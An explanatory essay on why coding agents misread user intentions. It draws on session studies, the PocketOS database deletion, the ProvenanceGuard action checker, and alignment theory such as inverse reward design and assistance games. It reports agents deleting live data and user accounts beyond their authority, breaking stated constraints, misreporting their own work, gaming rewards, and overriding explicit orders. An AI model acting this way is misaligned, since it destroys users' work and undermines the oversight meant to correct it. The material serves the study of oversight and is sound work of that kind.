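The slide example comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects to find episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes, discarded those the conversation didn't support, and sorted the remaining 16,118 by what had gone wrong. An episode could fall into several categories.

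| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

Misread intentions therefore account for about 4,340 episodes. Even if each occurred in a different session, they would have affected only 21% of the sessions. The 27% is a share of visible problems, so it doesn't mean that agents misunderstand 27% of requests.

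Tang and colleagues trace 44.1% of the misread intentions to underspecified instructions. For example, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent added infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The developer wanted separate pages and asked how to get to the next one. Both designs are common answers to the request. In this category, the agents seldom misunderstood a request completely and more often picked a plausible version that the developer hadn't meant.

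In the other 55.9%, the instruction was not labelled as the cause. Misread intentions were common when the agent went beyond the request, occurring in 39.3% of those episodes. The labels for causes are less certain than those for types of problem. When people checked a sample of 100 episodes, they found that GPT-5.4 had labelled the type correctly in 84% and the cause in 72%.

The true number of misread intentions could be higher, because the logs show no objection when a developer fixes or undoes the agent's work without commenting. The projects also came from developers who chose to publish their sessions, and they may work differently from others.

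Few of the recorded mistakes caused serious damage. In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust in the agent. In 8.4%, the agent damaged something that was easy to restore, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) the damage was hard to reverse. *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied over a quarter of the sessions, likewise found that most sessions went reasonably well. A language model gave 87.5% of them a success score of at least 50, on what appears to be a 100-point scale.

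These low rates of damage depend partly on people watching. Of the problems that the log showed were solved, the agent fixed 91.5% after the developer objected and only 3% without prompting. The results are weaker evidence about agents that work overnight, when nobody is there to object. Damage also spread further when developers ran agents from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger jobs. In those sessions, 31% of the damage affected the wider project, such as its branches or its live website, compared with 13% when the agent worked inside a code editor.

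### Intention, environment or execution

An agent may delete the wrong thing because it misunderstood the instruction, because it understood the instruction but was wrong about the files, or because it knew both and typed a bad command. Asking what information would have prevented the mistake can help distinguish these causes.

In the infinite scrolling case, the agent misread the developer's intention. It needed to know more about what the developer wanted, and it could not have learned this by inspecting the code.

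In another of Tang and colleagues' sessions, a developer reported errors in particular files. The agent replied that the files didn't exist and blamed outdated settings, but the same errors came back when the developer ran the build again. The agent knew that the developer wanted the build to work but had misread the environment, so a clearer request wouldn't have helped. An agent can also misread the environment when the instruction is explicit. If a user tells an agent to empty a folder that contains a link to a second folder, the agent may mistake the link for an ordinary subfolder and delete the files in the second folder.

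An agent can also understand an instruction correctly but make a mistake in carrying it out. One agent deploying code joined two commands with "&&", which the developer's version of PowerShell doesn't accept. It had the right goal and the right project, and it ran the commands separately once it saw the error. Mistakes like this are often easy to notice because the computer rejects the command. A misread intention usually produces no error message, since the program does exactly what the agent asked.

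Serious incidents are harder to classify. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it erased the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent had found a locally stored access token and used it to request that a storage volume be deleted. Railway's system treated this like any other authorized request.

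Ji and colleagues, citing reports of the incident, say the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. They use the incident as an example of an underspecified instruction because the instruction didn't limit the agent to that copy. That may be part of the explanation, but these accounts fit at least two causes. The agent may have misread the environment and believed that the volume belonged to the staging copy, or it may have known that the volume was live and misread the limits of what the user wanted, thinking the task justified deleting it.

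Crane also reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed specific safety rules that it had broken. If those rules were in its instructions, at least some of the limits weren't missing. But the explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible account from the conversation, which may not match what led to the action. Whatever the cause, a token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent.

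An agent can also repeat a mistake for a different reason. In one of the few episodes where the damage was hard to reverse, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the settings of the service that stored the user accounts, which replaced the existing collection of accounts and destroyed its data. Nothing suggests that the agent thought the developer wanted to lose those accounts, so it had probably misjudged what the change would do. After the developer objected furiously, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the accounts again. By then it had been told about the limit, so a vague instruction couldn't explain the second mistake.

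Misreading the user's intention and misreading the environment require different safeguards. A clarifying question can fix the first, but it may not fix the second, because the user may not know, for example, that a folder contains a link. The agent has to inspect what it is about to change. Asking for approval helps with both errors only if the user reads the request carefully. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may well approve a bad deletion too.

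### Tracing an action to what the user said

A more selective approach is to check every action before it runs and interrupt the user only if the action lacks support. ProvenanceGuard, a system by She and colleagues, stops an agent's action unless it can trace the action back to the user's request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier steps.

It uses a language model to make three checks, but only for tools that can change something. The first is whether the tool suits the agent's current step. If the user says "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent chooses a tool that sends money, the action fails this check.

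The second check concerns the details. An action *a* gives each of the tool's parameters *p* a value *v*, such as an amount or a recipient. Each value has to follow from some piece of evidence *e* in the request *u* or the history *h*:

for every (p, v) in a, there is an e in E(u, h) from which v follows

The system rejects an amount of $300 because nothing in the conversation supports it. The value doesn't have to appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the system accepts $1,700. It exempts values the agent is supposed to write, such as the text of an email.

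The third check looks for underspecified instructions and lets the agent proceed only if no other action would also pass the first two checks. When the user says "handle this payment request", both paying and rejecting it would pass, so the system stops the agent and the user has to choose. The system withholds the agent's proposed action from the model making this check, because the model might otherwise generate reasons to approve it.

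She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with an ordinary judge that was asked only whether an action was misaligned, meaning here that it departed from what the user wanted. They also tried putting all the provenance criteria into one prompt. The table shows averages over 11 models. The cases from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve missing information, while those from WorkBench contain a wider mix of mistakes.

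| | Ordinary judge | One provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: bad runs missed (of 148) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| WorkBench: bad runs missed (of 62) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: good runs interrupted (of 34) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: successful runs interrupted (of 326) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

ProvenanceGuard was very good at catching actions based on unjustified guesses. Much of the improvement came from telling the model what to look for, since the single prompt cut the missed cases in Agent-SafetyBench by two thirds. The separate checks removed most of the remaining misses. In WorkBench, they also reduced interruptions to well under half as many as the ordinary judge made.

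The benefit was less consistent for strong models on WorkBench. With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed 7.4% of the bad runs, while the ordinary judge missed 2.3%. With only 62 runs, that difference could be due to chance. But ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.2% of the successful runs, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary judge.

ProvenanceGuard needlessly interrupted 14.5% of good runs on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary judge. The difference isn't statistically significant, but 34 good runs are too few to rule out a real increase. Needless interruptions matter more in ordinary use, where bad runs are much rarer than the 81% in this test. If 50 runs in 1,000 were bad, ProvenanceGuard, at its Agent-SafetyBench rates, would catch 49 of them but also interrupt about 138 good runs, so nearly three quarters of its interruptions would be unnecessary. The ordinary judge would catch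 only 28 bad runs and interrupt about 104 good ones.

The checks took an average of 3.6 language model calls per case and cost about one cent, compared with a third of a cent for the ordinary judge. The delay averaged 2.9 seconds with the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which would be too slow for the cooking game but acceptable for checking a bank transfer.

ProvenanceGuard compares the tool with the agent's plan for the current step. The recorded runs didn't include these plans, so GPT-5 inferred them from the actions, and the results also depend on those inferences. If an agent's plan is wrong, an action can fit it and still be something the user doesn't want.

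Coding agents would be harder to check this way, because She and colleagues' method can't trace free-form text or code, including shell commands. An agent also learns many things the user never said. If an earlier search turned up a volume's ID, the ID would count as evidence, even though finding it doesn't give the agent permission to delete the volume. The third check might still catch the deletion if there were another plausible way to do the task.

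All three checks could miss an agent's misreading of its environment. If the user names the folder to empty, the agent's command follows directly from the user's words. The checks would not flag it unless an earlier step had revealed that the folder contained a link to somewhere else.

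## How intention errors relate to specification and alignment problems

ProvenanceGuard and the benchmarks before it assume that an agent should do what the person meant, although people sometimes mean to do something foolish and sometimes have no intention about the case an agent runs into. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that designers could have an AI system follow. For a simple request, all six usually lead to the same action, but they can lead to different ones.

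### What the model should recover

Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete the branches that nobody has changed since spring. She assumes it will keep the branch used for the current release. She has kept her old experiments in every earlier clean-up, but this time she wants them deleted. She doesn't know that one branch holds the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. Another contains the record of a mistake of hers that her team is investigating.

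| What the agent follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Deletes every branch unchanged since spring, including the release branch |
| Expressed intentions | Keeps the release branch and deletes the rest |
| Revealed preferences | Keeps her experiments too, because she always has |
| Informed preferences | Keeps the colleague's work, as she would want if she knew about it |
| Interest or well-being | Deletes the record of her mistake, if it could cost her her job |
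| Values | Keeps that record, because the team has a right to it |

Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against agents that follow instructions very literally, and cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. It is better for an agent to do what the person intends, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instructions and intentions. Closing that gap takes a lot of knowledge, though, including knowledge of the customs and institutions that let people understand what a phrase implies.

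The developer's intention also doesn't cover the whole task, because she has no intention about a colleague's work that she doesn't know exists. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger, partial plans that people fill in later. An agent that reaches the colleague's branch has to fill in the plan itself or ask the developer.

The agent could look at her past behaviour. The household robots described earlier did this, but they used behaviour as evidence of what the person wanted at that moment. If the agent treats revealed preferences as the standard, it keeps her experiments even though she has asked it to delete them. Gabriel also objects that many different goals would explain the same behaviour equally well, and that behaviour in ordinary conditions reveals little about emergencies. People also make choices that harm them, and they may settle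 for less because they have never had more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking on a link, which may neither benefit people nor reflect their values.

Informed preferences handle the case of the colleague's branch, but the agent has to infer what someone would want if they knew more, because it can't observe this directly. A fully informed person can also still be unkind. If the developer knew about the record of her mistake, she might want it deleted even more.

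Gabriel ultimately favours principles that let the person direct the AI to some extent, within limits that protect everyone else. This leaves open what a value is. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice and proposes that values are the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. Under this definition, "Delete anything older than three months" would be a rule, while caring about other people's work could be a value.

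An agent can often avoid choosing among these targets by telling the person what they don't know. If it reports that one branch holds the only copy of a colleague's work, the developer can form an intention about that branch. Telling her about the record of her mistake might not help, because she could order the agent to delete the record, and the agent would then need some standard besides what she wants.

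### What developers tell their models

AI companies also have to choose a target. In the Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI tells models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance in which models work to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions and uncertain details without steering the user.

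In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI aims mostly to align its models with people's intentions, within limits that the company sets. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one for models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company argues that if models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

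Anthropic combines more of Gabriel's targets. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), it asks its Claude models to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. It also asks them to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to care about their long-term well-being. These aims can conflict, and Anthropic mostly leaves the balance to the model's judgment because, as it explains in *Claude's new constitution*, people can apply specific rules badly in situations that nobody anticipated. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially dangerous behaviour.

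The two companies have similar rules on scope. A 2025 revision of the Model Spec tells agents to work within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals they may pursue, the side effects they may cause and when they must stop to ask. Anthropic wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do, and to be especially careful just before a destructive action. Either set of rules should lead an agent to keep the release branch and mention the colleague's work before touching it.

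Microsoft published a draft Humanist Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that its single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft hadn't yet trained any models on the draft and planned to start using a revised version in 2027. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, so an agent that finished a job by breaking a rule would have failed at it. This should discourage an agent from crossing a limit it knows about, but it does less for an agent that never realized the developer had a limit in mind.

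Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In maintenance tests by Ji and colleagues, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the wrong objects.

### Misunderstanding the person, or not trying

Whether an agent that deletes the colleague's work has failed at alignment depends partly on the definition. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a narrow one, in which an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but can still get things wrong. An assistant who buys apples, thinking the person likes them, is still aligned even if the person prefers oranges.

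In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano contrasted this with a much worse case, in which a system's goal is a world with a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Such a system might understand people perfectly. Better evidence about what people want would fix the apple problem but not the paperclip problem.

An intention error and an alignment problem can look the same in a log of commands. An agent may have deleted the branch because it believed "unchanged since spring" was the developer's whole criterion, or because it was pursuing a result that looked finished and gave no weight to whether she would object. The agent's own explanation afterwards is weak evidence of which happened, as in the PocketOS case.

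Changing the situation can help to distinguish an agent that misunderstood the instruction from one that is set on completing the task. If the agent misunderstood, it should behave differently once someone tells it about the colleague. It should also delete too little about as often as too much, unless the wording or the files favour one reading. If the agent is set on completing the task, it should keep finding reasons to finish. The agent that prepared to delete a developer's user accounts a second time fits this pattern, although it may only have misjudged what its change would do.

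Many of the errors in the earlier sections fall between these two cases. Training that rewards answers for looking complete can teach a model to guess when it should find out more. Such a model has no hostile goal and may have a good idea of what people want.

There is a good argument for calling this misalignment. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant also tries to do what the person wants when deciding whether to ask a question. It would consider how much the choice between apples and oranges matters to the person, how sure it is, and how annoying an interruption would be. If a model can detect that it is unsure and that a mistake would be serious, but proceeds because training rewarded proceeding, it doesn't meet this definition. The error is also systematic, and giving the model more information about one user won't remove it.

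However, the model may not be able to tell that it is unsure. An overconfident assistant, as GPT-5.1 was on Matsnev's benchmarks, could skip a clarifying question because it wrongly judges the instruction to be clear, which is a failure of ability. It is also hard to say what a language model is "trying" to do. And if every wrong guess counts as misalignment, the term no longer distinguishes an agent that wrongly guessed the user wanted apples from one that would resist being corrected.

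The most useful test for misalignment may be whether a model's guessing changes with what the person has at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was busy, which looks as if it was taking the user's wishes into account, if imperfectly. The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests hardly responded to how far the damage would spread. That looks more like misalignment, unless the agents didn't believe the warning.

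### A training reward as an incomplete instruction

Developers also specify what they want through rewards, which are numbers that training is designed to maximize. Like instructions, rewards leave out some of what developers want.

Specification gaming is when a system scores well on the objective its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. In Gabriel's example, an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

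Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that works well where they tested it:

P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r, M))

Here *r* is what the designer cares about, *r̃* is the reward they wrote down, and *M* is the environment they had in mind. *V* measures how well a robot following *r̃* would do in *M*, judged by *r*. The larger *β* is, the more reliably the designer picks a good reward. The robot can use Bayes' rule to infer the likely true rewards from the written one, as CLIPS did with sentences.

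In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot crossing terrain with dirt paths and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which the designer never thought of and so never penalized. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava if that is the shortest way. With inverse reward design, the robot instead takes into account that the training maps had no lava. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

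This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 5 points, and the robot thinks crossing the lava could itself be worth −100, 0 or +100 points, all equally likely. Those values average to zero, so the shortcut still looks 5 points better. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities, and the robot goes around.

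Standing instructions to a coding agent can fail in the same way. A team might write "delete any branch three months after its last change" when it has no release branches. The rule works well for a year. Once the first release branch has gone three months without a change, the agent can infer very little from the rule about what the team wants done with that branch, because nobody was thinking of release branches when they wrote the rule.

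A robot's surroundings can supply some of what an instruction leaves out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. The method compares what people might have done under different preferences, and favours the preferences that would have led to the room as it is now.

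An intact vase can be strong evidence that someone cares about it. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who doesn't care has a 5% chance of knocking it over on each trip past it, and a person who does care has a 0.1% chance. After 60 trips, the vase has about a 5% chance of being intact in the first case and a 94% chance in the second, so it is about 20 times as likely to survive if the person cares. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, its survival is no evidence either way.

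An agent cleaning up branches could reason similarly. An unmerged branch that has survived three clean-ups is probably there because someone wants it. If nobody has ever cleaned up, a branch's age may show only that people forgot about it. The method needs a model of how people act and how long they have been acting. Without one, a robot might infer that people want dirty dishes left where they are.

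Instructions and rewards differ once the work begins, because an agent can stop in the middle of a task and ask whether "old" includes the release branch. In ordinary training, the model usually can't ask what the reward is meant to cover. The training process keeps computing the reward and adjusting the model, whether or not the reward covers the case. Developers can change the reward before the next round if they notice a problem.

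Training also searches much harder for gaps in a specification than an agent does when it follows an instruction. The agent following an instruction generally knows a great deal about what people want, and it may try only one or two ways of carrying the instruction out. A boat-racing agent in training tries enormous numbers of routes without knowing what a race is for, and keeps whatever scores well.

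A flawed reward also has longer-lasting effects than a misread instruction. It becomes part of how the model behaves on every later task, whereas a player can correct an agent that misreads "one more". The flaw can also cause intention errors. For example, Li, Wu and Meng's reward for asking at the right time did not depend on how bad a mistake would be.

### When inferring beats obeying

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described the general problem as a game between a person and a robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now often call it an assistance game. Both players get exactly the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Together they try to maximize

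E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

Here *s* is the state of the world, *aᴴ* is the person's action, and *aᴿ* is the robot's. *θ* is the person's preferences, which the robot has to infer, and *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less. Because the robot's reward depends on preferences it doesn't know, it has a reason to watch the person and learn from them.

The person has a reason to act in ways that inform the robot about their preferences. In one example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples. But if the robot takes this to mean that they mainly want staples, it makes 90 more, and the total value is 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. This first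 move is worth slightly less on its own, but it leads to a higher total because of what the robot learns from it. Grice's cooperative speakers similarly choose their words to inform their listeners.

A robot in an assistance game doesn't have to obey orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows a person's literal orders with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. It shows that the second robot can do better if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences.

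Suppose someone consistently prefers either tea or coffee, but orders the one they prefer only 80% of the time. A robot that obeys each morning's order brings the better drink 80% of the time. A robot that remembers every order and goes with the majority would be right about 99% of the time by the eleventh morning. If the person has ordered coffee eight times and tea twice, and now orders tea, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that they prefer coffee, so the robot should bring coffee. If the person always ordered correctly, inferring their preference would give the same result as obeying.

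Suppose the tea is for a visitor. The robot's model doesn't include visitors, so the robot is 99.9% sure of something false. The obedient robot gets it right without needing to understand the order. Milli and colleagues found that performance degrades when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about or misjudges how rational they are. They suggest that robots look for signs that their model is wrong and otherwise err on the side of obedience. This resembles the problem of a goal that isn't on the list, where the robot can also be confident and wrong.

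The tea robot sees the same choice every day, and very little can change between one day and the next. A coding agent usually lacks both advantages. It may get one instruction about old branches in a year, from someone it knows only through the current conversation, so it has much less reason to trust its own guess about what the person wants over the wording of the instruction.

But obeying also requires an instruction that specifies what to do. An agent can't carry out "one more" without working out what to chop, so a model that infers "one more tomato" isn't disobeying anyone. However, if the developer says to delete her experiments and the agent keeps them because she has always kept them before, it has overruled her.

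This suggests interpreting instructions liberally where they leave something out and much more literally where they are explicit. Agents should also be more careful about inferring permissions than limits, because an agent that infers an unstated limit may do too little, and the person can tell it to continue, while one that infers an unstated permission may delete something permanently. When an explicit order looks like a mistake, the agent can usually say so and wait, which neither of the two tea robots could do.

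### Whether better inference would solve much of alignment

There is a strong case that better intention inference would solve a large part of the alignment problem. In Gabriel's example, an agent that understood intentions would infer that it should not destroy property or human life while doing a mundane task. If Midas's wish had been granted as he intended, he would have become rich and still been able to eat. Intention inference could also help build agents that do more than follow instructions, because an agent that can infer what a person wants today may be able to infer what they would want after thinking about it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) allows that following intentions may be an important step toward aligning AI with the values of a whole society.

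Anthropic's approach depends partly on models understanding why people want them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic argues that models need this understanding to exercise good judgment in new situations.

However, an agent can know what someone wants and not do it. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, agents broke explicit constraints more often than they misread what the developer wanted. Inferring intentions better would help much less with the broken constraints, because the developer had already stated them. Some of those agents had probably lost track of the constraints in a long session, which is a problem of memory or attention. But an agent can also know a constraint and give it too little weight, and more evidence about the developer's wishes wouldn't change that. Christiano's paperclip system is the extreme case. Understanding people better would make it more dangerous, because it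 could predict how they would try to stop it.

The intention may also be bad. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. If someone wants to break into another person's account, inferring this accurately only makes an agent better at helping them do it. Developers therefore set some limits that don't depend on what the user wants. Microsoft's draft, as Woollacott reports, forbids models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

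Sometimes there is no definite intention to infer. Someone who types "improve this codebase" may not know what they want until they see a few possibilities. An agent that picks one and carries it out has made the choice for them, even though it can't be wrong about an intention they haven't formed. They may then accept the result because it is finished and looks reasonable. People also have less reason to check an assistant that is usually right about what they want, so good inference could make them check less carefully, as clarifying questions did in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

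A model that is confident in its inference can also override decisions that people have already made. For example, an agent that is sure a developer will regret deleting her experiments may keep them even though she has decided to delete them. OpenAI cites respect for human autonomy as a reason for models to follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

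A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* raises a further objection. When a model is supposed only to follow instructions, its failure to cooperate is a clear warning that something has gone wrong, but a model with complicated goals could be acting on them as its developers hoped. The comment is about giving models ambitious values, and it applies with less force to a model that only tries to work out what its user meant. But the developer who finds her experiments still there has a smaller version of the same problem, because she can't tell whether the agent misunderstood her, decided it knew better or ignored her. It would help if the agent had to report every departure from her explicit words before acting on it, which would also let her refuse.
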